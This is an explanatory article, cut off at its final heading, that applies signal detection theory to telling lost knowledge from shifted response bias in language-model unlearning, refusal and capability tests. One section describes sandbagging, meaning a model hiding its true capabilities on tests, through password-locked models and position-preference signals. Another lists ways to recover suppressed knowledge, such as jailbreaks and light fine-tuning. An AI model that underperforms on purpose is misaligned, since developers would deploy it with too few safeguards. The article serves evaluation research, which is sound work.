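# Telling lost capability from shifted response bias in unlearning, refusal and sandbagging tests

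## Two explanations for a lower test score

A language model can score lower on a test for two reasons. It may have lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may still have that ability but answer by a different rule. Psychologists have long faced the same ambiguity with human subjects, and they usually resolve it with signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. People who try to remove knowledge from language models, train them to refuse requests, or test them for dangerous abilities now face the same problem.

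Suppose a model answers 65% of a set of four-option questions correctly, but only 26% after its developers alter it. These figures are invented, but *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real case, in which accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%. The obvious explanation is that the model no longer knows the material. A score of 26% is consistent with blind guessing, which averages 25% on four-option questions and varies by a point or so either way on a test of 1,000 questions.

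Other explanations fit the score equally well. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that always answers C also scores about 25%. A model that declines 60% of the questions and answers the other 40% with its original 65% accuracy scores 26% overall. Or the model may avoid answers it knows. A model that knew about 53% of the answers and guessed at the rest would originally have scored 65%. If it now gives a wrong letter on roughly three quarters of the questions it knows and still guesses at the rest, its score falls to near 26%.

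Lost knowledge is the only one of these accounts in which the network no longer contains what produced the 65%. In the others, the network still contains it, but the way it leads to the recorded answer has changed. These accounts can also combine. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) point out in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that a model that can no longer write coherent text could also give a wrong letter.

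### From token probabilities to a recorded answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To produce a reply, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

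Evaluators mostly work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. A token certain to come next has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values, such as about −0.5 for a probability of 0.62 and −2.3 for 0.10. The probability of a phrase is a product of many numbers below one, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The difference in log-probability between two possible next tokens equals the difference in their logits, so it does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

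In a common multiple-choice format, the prompt gives the question, lists the options beside the letters A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator looks up the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write anything. The table below gives made-up probabilities for one question whose correct answer is B.

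| Next token | Original model | After a push towards C | After a push towards declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| B (correct) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.0062 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| All other tokens | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.9920 |
| Most probable letter | B | C | B |
| Answer margin | +1.8 | −0.5 | +1.8 |

The answer margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer to the same question. The push towards C adds 3 to that letter's logit and would do so on every question, whatever option C contained. This makes the recorded answer wrong, but the log-probability of B still exceeds that of A by 1.8, as before, so the information that favoured B over A is intact.

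The push towards declining moves nearly all the probability to the opening word of a refusal, so a user would see a refusal. But B is still the most probable letter by an unchanged margin, so a scorer that looks only at the four letters records a correct answer. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Scoring a fixed list of permitted answers returns a result even when the model is about to write something else, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one within the list discards everything outside it. They check for this by adding up the probability of the options' first tokens, which they call option mass. In the table, option mass is 0.80 for the original model and 0.008 after the push towards declining. A tendency to decline can therefore sharply lower the score on a test of written replies without changing the score on a test of letter probabilities.

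Accuracy also hides the size of a change. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that each question counts as 0 or 1. A model whose probability for the right answer climbs steadily therefore gains nothing until that answer overtakes the others. When the right answer's margin over its closest rival falls, a drop from +0.1 to −0.1 loses the model one question, the same as a drop from +5 to −5. A fall of 39 percentage points in accuracy could therefore come from small drops in margin or large ones.

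The letter layout is one choice among several. Qian and colleagues also describe a cloze layout, in which the prompt contains only the question and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer as a continuation, and a hybrid that lists the options without letters and again scores their full text. An answer y usually has several tokens, so its score given the prompt x is a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σ_j log P(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

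Every extra token lowers the sum of an answer's token log-probabilities, which favours short answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, list the usual corrections: dividing by the answer's length in tokens or bytes, or subtracting the log-probability that the answer has without the question. Each correction can change which answer scores highest. Scoring the answer's letter instead of its text can also change the result, so a test score may fall under one method but not the other.

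Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces do not expose log-probabilities, which leaves evaluators with only the written reply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, therefore ranks answers by log-likelihood for models with public weights and uses generated text for closed models.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning grew out of legal demands to delete personal data. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose effects the model should keep. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition. Training involves randomness, so one dataset yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is approximate if the distance between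 the two distributions, under a stated measure, is within a chosen tolerance.

The never-learned model, which Feng and colleagues call the retain model, is trained without the forget set. Its score is the standard for real absence of knowledge, and that score can be above 25% because the model can still reason its way to some answers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image model that could produce something resembling Spiderman although its developers had removed every copyrighted picture of the character from the training data. If a never-learned model had scored 40% on the test in the opening example, 26% would be too low for simple forgetting and would point to some further change.

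Retraining a large model is often too expensive, and for a target such as "knowledge useful for bioweapons" nobody can list the exact documents to leave out. Most work on language models therefore uses "unlearning" for any training meant to remove knowledge, whether or not it succeeds. Yoon and colleagues object to this usage because a model that has only stopped giving an answer can then be mistaken for one that no longer knows it.

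Unlearning methods usually minimise a forget loss plus a weight λ times a retain loss. The retain loss penalises damage to everything the model isn't meant to forget. Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families by forget loss.

One family of unlearning methods pushes the model's outputs away from those of the original. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the text in the forget set less probable. Without limits, gradient ascent tends to damage the model badly, so later versions add them. For example, negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises the ratio of the new probability of a forget-set answer to its original probability, and the penalty flattens out as the ratio approaches zero.

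Another family of unlearning methods disrupts internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the network so that the activations of a middle layer move towards a fixed random vector whenever the input comes from the forget set. The aim is to keep useful information from reaching the later layers.

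The remaining family of methods trains the model to decline. Developers pair forget-set questions with replies such as "I don't know" and train the model on the pairs in the ordinary way, or they train it to prefer the refusal to the true answer. Neither objective requires the model to discard that answer.

Each of these forget losses rewards a change in outputs or activations, and none uses a model that never learned the forget set as its target. Training can produce the rewarded change while information about the forget set remains elsewhere in the network.

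### Refusal and sandbagging

A refusal is a reply that openly declines a request and does not comply with it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separates this from partial refusal, in which the model complies but adds a disclaimer or ethical warning. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusals based on a lack of knowledge from those based on the danger of the request. A test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for either kind. Even "I don't know" is ambiguous, since a model may say it because it has no answer or because it was trained to say it about that topic.

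Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, define it as a model concealing its true capabilities. "Deliberate" need not imply a plan. As a stand-in for strategic behaviour, they use models trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The better score with the password confirms that the models had the ability even when they did badly. They also warn that shallow unlearning could accidentally instil sandbagging, leaving a model that still has the dangerous ability developers tried to remove but fails to show it.

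### Where a decision rule acts

Between the information in a network and the answer on a score sheet, a decision rule can act at three places.

A shift in response bias changes whether the model answers at all. The model's next token can begin an answer or something else, such as a refusal. Training can shift probability between these options without changing how the model ranks the answers, as in the last column of the table. Guo and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work between a model that fails to enter an answering mode and one that enters it but selects the wrong candidate.

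Response bias also affects which option the model picks. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) proposed two sources of preference unrelated to content: token bias, which gives extra probability to a particular letter, and position bias, which favours a place in the list, such as the first or the last. Evaluators can look for these preferences by moving the correct answer. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) did this by running every question four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. This method reveals a preference but cannot distinguish between a favoured letter and a favoured position, because each letter always appears in the same position. Either an intervention or sandbagging may create such a preference. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*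 (2026) treats a preference for certain positions as a possible sign of sandbagging.

Finally, software outside the network picks each token from the probabilities, using a rule the evaluator sets. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the original model in the table had the same probabilities on every question, with only the letters changing places, greedy decoding would give a score of 100%. Random sampling would give 62%, or 77.5% if the evaluator allowed only the four letters. A setting called temperature divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. Low values approach greedy decoding, and high values flatten the probabilities. Two evaluators who differ only in this setting can report very different scores for the same model.

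Signal detection theory separately measures how well the evidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′) and how much evidence a given response requires (criterion, c).

### Why the difference matters

A model can recover suppressed knowledge without being taught it again. Yoon and colleagues list ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material. Some change only the input: a paraphrase, a question in another language, or a jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get round a model's training. Others change the model, through a little further training, direct manipulation of its activations, or quantisation, a routine compression that stores the weights at lower precision. If the knowledge is lost, someone has to supply it again, in training data or in the prompt.

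The consequences depend on what the intervention was for. If a person has asked a company to erase their data, a model that still holds the data but does not output it may not meet the request. If the company only wants to stop a chatbot from reproducing a copyrighted character, the goal is suppression, and removing the training images would not guarantee it. Bogen and colleagues stress that removal and suppression are separate aims that may have different standing in law. In tests for dangerous abilities, the serious mistake is to read underperformance as inability. Developers use the results to decide how many safeguards a model needs, so they may release a model that hides an ability with too few safeguards.

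It also matters who might attack the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from behavioural suppression to true forgetting, with weakened but surviving knowledge in between. According to this survey, suppression holds against outsiders who can only send ordinary prompts, whereas true forgetting would hold even against someone with full access to the weights. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights has that access.

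## Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes tasks in which an observer sorts items into two classes using imperfect evidence. It grew out of 1950s research on detecting faint signals in noise. *Signal detection theory and psychophysics* (Green and Swets, 1966) set it out for psychologists, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, jury decisions, lie detection and memory.

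The theory has also helped explain why factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. Remedies for a change in bias would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

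Suppose a language model answers "true" or "false" to 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. The theory assumes that each statement produces an amount of evidence for "true" that a single number can express. This could be the log-probability of answering "true" minus that of answering "false". True statements produce more evidence on average, but an obscure truth may produce less than a plausible falsehood, so the distributions for true and false statements overlap.

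The model answers "true" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that it calls true, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that it calls true. These two rates describe its performance completely, because the shares of true and false statements that it calls false are 1 − H and 1 − FA.

In the simplest version of the theory, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation, which is the unit of evidence. If the evidence averages 0 for false statements and 2 for true ones, and the cut-off is halfway between them at 1, the evidence exceeds the cut-off for 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones.

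Suppose one intervention raises the cut-off to 2 and leaves the evidence unchanged. The model then calls only half of the true statements true, and 2.3% of the false ones. A second intervention destroys the information, so both distributions centre on the cut-off and the model calls half of each class true.

| | H | FA | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 | 84% |
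| Cut-off raised | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| Information lost | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A test containing only true statements cannot distinguish these interventions, since the model gets 500 out of 1,000 right in both cases. When tested on the false statements, the model with a raised cut-off calls about 23 of them true, while the model without information calls 500 true. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes testing only one class as a surprisingly common mistake in memory research. A person who answers "yes" to all 25 faces they saw earlier may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of them and say "yes" to every face.

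### Calculating d′ and c

The formulas use a function z that converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, a proportion p of the values lies below the point z(p) standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.023) is about −2. Spreadsheets and statistics packages include this function.

Put the centre of the false statements at 0, the centre of the true statements at d′ and the cut-off at k. The share of false statements above the cut-off is FA, which gives z(FA) = −k. The share of true statements above it is H, which gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k and leaves the distance between the centres:

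d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Adding them gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two centres, k − d′/2:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

With the raised cut-off, d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = −½(0 − 2) = 1. The value of c is positive when the model requires more evidence to answer "true" than an unbiased observer would, and negative when it requires less. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses this interpretation.

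Because c is a distance from the midpoint, it can change when the cut-off does not. Suppose an intervention reduces the evidence for true statements to the level of the false ones, and the cut-off stays at 1. H falls to 0.16, FA remains 0.16 and d′ drops to 0, but c rises from 0 to 1 because the midpoint has moved down. So when d′ has changed too, a change in c is weak evidence that the model has adopted a new rule. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) defines the criterion from the false-alarm rate alone, and that measure would not change in this example.

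Sridharan and colleagues also explain why these formulas do not apply directly to tasks with more alternatives. If an observer watches several locations and applies a separate cut-off to each, the evidence may exceed two cut-offs at once, and the two-class theory has no rule for choosing between those locations. They solve this by giving each location its own dimension of evidence. The same problem arises if an evaluator treats each option in a four-option question as a separate true-or-false judgement.

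The number c also combines every source of response bias. A model may call few statements true because it requires strong evidence, or because it favours the word "false". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which tested whether language models can judge when to use a tool. They asked each question in a normal form, where "Yes" meant using the tool, and in reversed forms, such as whether using it would be a mistake. A preference for "No" makes a model look more cautious in the normal form and less cautious in the reversed ones, whereas real caution about the tool appears in both. In four of the 16 models, most of the apparent caution came from a preference for "No". The other twelve were still cautious after correcting for that preference.

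### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every possible cut-off. When the cut-off is extremely high, the model never answers "true", so both rates are 0 and its point is in the bottom left corner. As the cut-off falls, both rates rise until the model answers "true" to everything and the point reaches the top right corner, where both rates are 1.

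When d′ is 2, the curve climbs steeply and then levels off, passing through hit rates of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98 at false-alarm rates of 0.023, 0.16 and 0.50. Raising the cut-off moves the model's point down and to the left along this curve, whereas losing information lowers the curve itself. A partial loss, to a d′ of 1, gives a flatter curve with a hit rate of 0.69 at a false-alarm rate of 0.31. A complete loss gives the straight diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

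The area under the curve, AUC, summarises its height in one number that does not depend on the cut-off. It is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect discrimination. For two normal distributions with equal spread it follows from d′:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion, the inverse of z. A d′ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92, and a d′ of 1 gives 0.76. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen true statement produces more evidence than a randomly chosen false one, which connects it to forced-choice tests.

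A single yes-or-no test gives only one point on the curve. To get more, psychologists ask people to rate their confidence, then count only the top rating as "yes", then the top two, and so on. A six-level scale gives five points. Evaluators of language models can often get even more, because a log-probability is already a graded score and they can apply any cut-off to it.

Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, show that a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can mislead. In their invented example, Tim and John each see 1,000 objects and later try to recognise them among 1,000 new ones. Tim recognises 900 but also claims to have seen 500 of the new objects. John recognises 800 and makes 150 false alarms. Tim's d′ is 1.28 and John's is 1.88, so John seems to have the better memory. He also scores higher on percent correct and on hit rate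 minus false-alarm rate.

Brady and colleagues then show how strongly each object registered in Tim's memory, on a six-level scale. If Tim had answered "old" only at the top three levels, he would have had 850 hits and 100 false alarms, better than John on both counts, and a d′ of 2.3. His d′ ranges from about 1.0 to 2.3 across the five possible cut-offs, although his memory is the same at each. The formula for d′ removes the effect of the cut-off only if the evidence has the distributions that the formula assumes, and Tim's does not.

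### When the distributions differ in spread

Unequal spread is a common way for the assumptions to fail. Brady and colleagues expect it in memory experiments because people study some items more thoroughly than others, which adds variation to the old items but not the new ones. True statements could similarly vary more than false ones if a model's training data repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others once.

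Suppose the evidence values for false statements centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those for true statements centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 1.25. With a cut-off at 0, H is 0.95 and FA is 0.50, which gives a d′ of 1.6. Raising the cut-off to 2 changes H to 0.50 and FA to 0.023, which gives a d′ of 2.0. The criterion shift looks like a 25% gain in sensitivity, even though the distributions are unchanged. Lowering the cut-off from 2 back to 0 would look like a loss of sensitivity.

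If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) turns the ROC curve into a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope s is the standard deviation of the false statements divided by that of the true ones. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal, and 1/1.25, or 0.8, in the example. A single yes-or-no test cannot determine the slope because it gives only one point, and lines of any slope can pass through it.

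Once several points have fixed the slope, a modified measure of sensitivity allows for it:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

d_a is the distance between the two distributions' centres divided by the square root of their mean variance. It equals d′ when s is 1. In the example, d_a is 1.77 at every cut-off, and the AUC, Φ(d_a/√2), is 0.89. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found slopes well below 1 in three language models. The paper defines s as we do here but prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio.

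Joining the measured points with straight lines gives an AUC without assuming normal distributions. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this usually underestimates the area because the real curve bulges above the lines, and they prefer to fit a normal model that allows unequal spreads. But either method reduces the curve to one number, which would not show whether two models' curves cross. Curves from distributions with different spreads can cross, so one model may have more hits than the other at low false-alarm rates and fewer at high ones.

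### Rates of 0 and 1

A model that never calls a false statement true has a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two standard corrections. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to the number of items in each class, even when no rate is 0 or 1. The other correction changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items in the class. The second correction is more common, but the log-linear correction may be less biased.

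Either way, d′ can depend heavily on the size of the test. For a model with a hit rate of 0.50 and no false alarms, replacing 0 with 0.5/n gives a d′ of 1.96 on a test with 20 false statements and 3.29 on one with 1,000. The larger test provides better evidence that false alarms are rare, but neither value is a precise measurement. Wixted recommends changing the procedure if extreme rates are frequent, for instance by using harder items or more of them.

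If a model answers "false" to everything, its hit and false-alarm rates are both 0, and most researchers set d′ to 0 by convention. But a model with a very high cut-off for answering "true" would give the same answers however good its evidence was. The evaluator therefore can't tell lost capability from response bias using the written answers alone, and needs graded scores or a test that makes the model use both responses.

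### Accuracy and calibration error

Accuracy on equal numbers of true and false statements is the average of H and 1 − FA. Under the simple normal model, it depends on both quantities:

accuracy = ½[Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

For any positive d′, accuracy is highest when c is 0 and falls as the cut-off moves in either direction. Raising the cut-off in the worked example lowers accuracy from 84% to 74%. A model with c = 0 whose d′ had fallen from 2 to 1.28 would also score 74%.

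Dong and colleagues found a real example on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call a software tool when a request needs one. Balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. The gemma model rarely called the tool, even when it should have. The Phi model called it on most requests, including many that did not need it. The two models separated the two kinds of request about equally well, but gemma needed to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

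Ordinary accuracy also depends on the mix of items. If 90% of the statements are true, a model that always answers "true" scores 90% even if it cannot tell true statements from false ones. Swets (1986) notes in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* that a critic of an early tornado-forecasting study had made this point by 1885.

Expected calibration error instead measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The evaluator groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right has a calibration error of 0, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another model that also gets 60% right, but gives every right answer 90% confidence and every wrong one 80%, has a calibration error of 0.38, even though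 its confidence separates the two perfectly.

Cacioli compared two models on factual questions, treating each model's correct answers as the signal and its wrong ones as the noise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lower calibration error, 0.089 against 0.112 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. But Mistral had the higher d_a, 1.97 against 1.39, and a more lenient criterion. Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and needs only a different criterion. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because Llama had the higher AUC, 0.77 against 0.71, and Mistral's d_a changed substantially when Cacioli grouped the scores differently.

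### Threshold models of guessing

Signal detection theory treats evidence as a matter of degree. Threshold models assume instead that an observer either knows an item or has no information about it and guesses. In one version, a model recognises a true statement with probability p, recognises a false statement with the same probability, and otherwise guesses "true" with probability g:

H = p + (1 − p)g

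FA = (1 − p)g

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives p = H − FA, the share of items the model can answer without guessing. In another version, the model can recognise true statements but not false ones, and it guesses on every item it doesn't recognise. FA then equals g, the rate at which it guesses "true", and p = (H − FA)/(1 − FA), a traditional correction for guessing.

These models can lead to different conclusions from signal detection theory on the same data. In the worked example, raising the cut-off left d′ at 2 but lowered H − FA from 0.68 to 0.48. Under the two-way threshold model, this change would mean that the tested model had lost nearly a third of its knowledge and become much less willing to guess "true". Conversely, if the threshold model is correct, p stays at 0.68 and g falls from 0.50 to 0.05, then H is about 0.70 and FA about 0.016. The formula for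 d′ then gives 2.7 instead of 2.0, so a change in guessing alone looks like a gain in sensitivity.

With equal numbers of true and false statements, percent correct equals ½(1 + H − FA), so treating it as a pure measure of knowledge still assumes the two-way threshold model. Swets argues that every such index implies a theory, which researchers can check against the ROC curve. Threshold models predict a straight line, because changing the guessing rate moves H and FA in fixed proportion, while models with normally distributed evidence predict a curve.

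Swets judged the data clear enough to grade the indices. He gave a D to those that imply a threshold model, a C to d′ and others that assume equal spread, and a B to those that let the spreads differ. More recent evidence mostly supports his ranking. The memory experiments that Brady and colleagues collected generally produced curved, asymmetric ROCs, though a few were close to straight. The appropriate model can therefore vary by task, and results from human memory do not establish which one fits a language model's knowledge of facts.

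Choosing the wrong measure of sensitivity can mislead a field for a long time, as it did in research on belief bias. In these experiments, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. They accept about 70% of invalid conclusions that are believable but only 10% of those that are not. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − FA) was higher for unbelievable conclusions, and psychologists spent about thirty years trying to explain why people reasoned better about them. When researchers collected full ROC data, they found that both kinds of conclusion fell on the same bowed curve. Believability had changed people's readiness to answer "valid" but not the accuracy of their reasoning.

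Knowing the theory does not guarantee the right diagnosis either. Starns, Cataldo and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing theoretical conclusions with blinded inference to investigate a potential inference crisis*, ran a memory experiment in which they varied how often people studied each word and which kind of error the instructions told them to avoid. They sent unlabelled data from seven pairs of conditions to 27 groups of memory researchers and asked how likely it was that the conditions in each pair differed in memory strength. Nearly half the groups scored below a level that a valid method should exceed nine times out of ten. No method of analysis stood out. Fourteen groups tried again with confidence ratings, which allow full ROC curves, and the largest changes in their judgements were for the worse.

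In one pair, everyone had studied the words three times and only the instructions differed. The hit rates were almost identical, at 0.873 and 0.875, but the false-alarm rate was 0.239 under the lenient instructions and 0.126 under the strict ones. The d′ calculated from these averages is 1.9 for the lenient condition and 2.3 for the strict one. The experts' estimates of the probability that memory strength differed were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%. Each condition had only 24 participants, so chance differences between the groups may explain part of the rise in d′, and unequal spreads of evidence could also explain some of it.

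## What equal probabilities for right and wrong answers show

If a model gives right and wrong answers the same probability after unlearning, it is natural to conclude that the knowledge has gone. The argument runs:

1. After the intervention, the model gives correct and incorrect answers equal probability.
2. A model that gives them equal probability cannot tell them apart.
3. So the model no longer has the knowledge.

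In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) distinguish unlearning a fact from obfuscating it, which means burying it under false ones. One of their examples asks for the birthplace of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach and offers Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin. They expect an obfuscated model to still favour Rantzau, the right answer, and a model that has unlearned the fact to give all three almost equal probability.

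Their unlearning method, DF-MCQ, directly trains the model to give every option equal probability. It generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each target person and minimises the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's probabilities for the option letters and a flat distribution. A retain loss preserves the model's answers about other people. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct spread its probability over the options about as evenly as a random guesser would, and it declined to answer 92.72% of open questions about the targets.

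The flat probabilities are weak evidence of removal because the training rewards them. The loss depends only on the option letters, so training can lower it by breaking the link between an answer and its letter, without affecting the model's knowledge of the fact. The refusals are not fully independent evidence either. Although the training questions contained no refusals, Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate so that the model would refuse.

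The first premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that the probabilities are equal on every question or only on average, and that they are exactly equal or only close. If they are exactly equal on every question, the second premise holds for that scoring method, because only an arbitrary tie-break can choose between the answers. Evaluators usually observe near-equality or equality on average, and neither implies that the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Even exact ties on every question would not establish the conclusion, because asking in another way might still separate the answers.

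### Four sets of margins

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. If the answer margin is m and the two probabilities sum to one, the right answer's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The table shows four possible results.

| Margins | Mean margin | Right answer's probability | Wrong probability ÷ right | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 100% |
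| Half +3, half −3 | 0 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.05 or 20 | 50% |
| All −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0% |
| Random noise around 0 | about 0 | varies around 0.5 | varies around 1 | about 50% |

When every margin is +0.05, the model ranks the right answer first every time, so greedy decoding scores 100%. Random sampling would score only 51%, because the average probabilities of right and wrong answers are 0.512 and 0.488. The entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, is 99.95% of its maximum, so by that measure alone the model would appear to be guessing.

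The size of a margin matters only relative to how much margins vary. If margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.05, 99% are positive when the standard deviation is 0.02, but only 52% are positive when it is 1. Rounding can also hide small margins. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so a gap of 0.05 between two logits of that size can disappear.

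The right answers may have a small, consistent margin over the wrong ones because they are more natural sentences, not because the model retains something from the forget set. In that case, a model never trained on the forget set would also give them higher probability.

When half the margins are +3 and half are −3, right and wrong answers have the same average probability, although the model strongly prefers one answer on every question. Training on false replacement facts might produce this pattern if the model learned them for half the questions. A model that had never seen the material might also produce it by confidently choosing whichever answer sounded more likely.

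Paraphrasing the questions shows whether these preferences are stable. If the margins are noise that changes with the wording, two paraphrases of a question will produce the same preferred answer only half the time. Fixed preferences will agree every time, but they may still contain no information about the truth. They are informative if something besides the answer key identifies the questions where the model prefers the wrong answer. Suppose the 50 positive margins all concern one author and the 50 negative ones another. Anyone who reversed the model's choices for the second author would get every question right. If only the answer key identifies those questions, the model's choices can't be used to find the right answers.

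With two options and every margin at −1, accuracy is zero, but choosing the less probable answer gives a perfect score. The model separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and the decision rule selects the wrong one. With four options, reversing the rule may not work, because the right answer could rank second, third or fourth. Ruling out the most probable answer and guessing among the rest would then score only 33%.

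Some evaluations reward such a reversal. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) measures forgetting as one minus accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. A model that guesses blindly scores 0.75, and one that always avoids the right answer scores a perfect 1. None of the seven methods compared exceeded 0.75, so this flaw did not affect their ranking. *TULIP* (2026) instead sets a target of 25% accuracy on WMDP, which avoids rewarding a reversal. However, a model could still meet that target with half its margins reversed or with a strong preference for one letter.

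If the margins are pure noise, this scoring method gives no information about the right answers. Other methods might, such as asking for a written answer or using a probe to read the model's activations. A small test can also miss a weak signal. On 100 two-option questions, a blind guesser will usually score between 40% and 60%. A model with a d′ of 0.2 should score about 56%, and an evaluator would need roughly 620 questions for an 80% chance of distinguishing that score from guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

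### Forced choice and the area under the ROC curve

Accuracy on a two-option forced-choice test equals the area under the yes-or-no ROC curve for the same evidence, a result known as the area theorem.

To see why, let X be the evidence from a randomly chosen true statement and Y the evidence from a randomly chosen false one. In a forced choice between them, the observer is right when X exceeds Y. In the yes-or-no task, the hit rate at cut-off k is the probability that X exceeds k. The area under the ROC curve is the average hit rate as the false-alarm rate runs evenly from 0 to 1, which is the same as drawing the cut-off at random from the false statements' evidence. Replacing k with Y gives

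AUC = P(X > Y) + ½P(X = Y)

where the last term splits ties evenly.

The theorem assumes that both tasks use the same evidence, that X and Y are independent, and that the observer chooses the larger value without favouring either position. It does not require normal distributions, but if they are normal with equal spread, X − Y has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which gives the earlier formula Φ(d′/√2).

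With a d′ of 2, forced-choice accuracy is therefore 92%, while the best possible accuracy on single true-or-false statements is 84%. The evidence about each statement is equally strong in both formats, but a forced choice provides evidence about two statements. Adding more options lowers accuracy. If the evidence for each option is independent, a d′ of 1 gives 76% with two options and about 55% with four. So a drop in accuracy between two test formats need not reflect any change in the model.

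AUC depends only on which of two scores is larger, so it doesn't change under any rescaling that preserves their order, such as taking logarithms, adding a constant to every score or dividing every score by 100. Dividing by 100 would shrink margins of +5 to +0.05 and make confident probabilities nearly flat without any loss of discrimination, but mean margins and entropy would both change a lot.

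### Ranking within questions and across them

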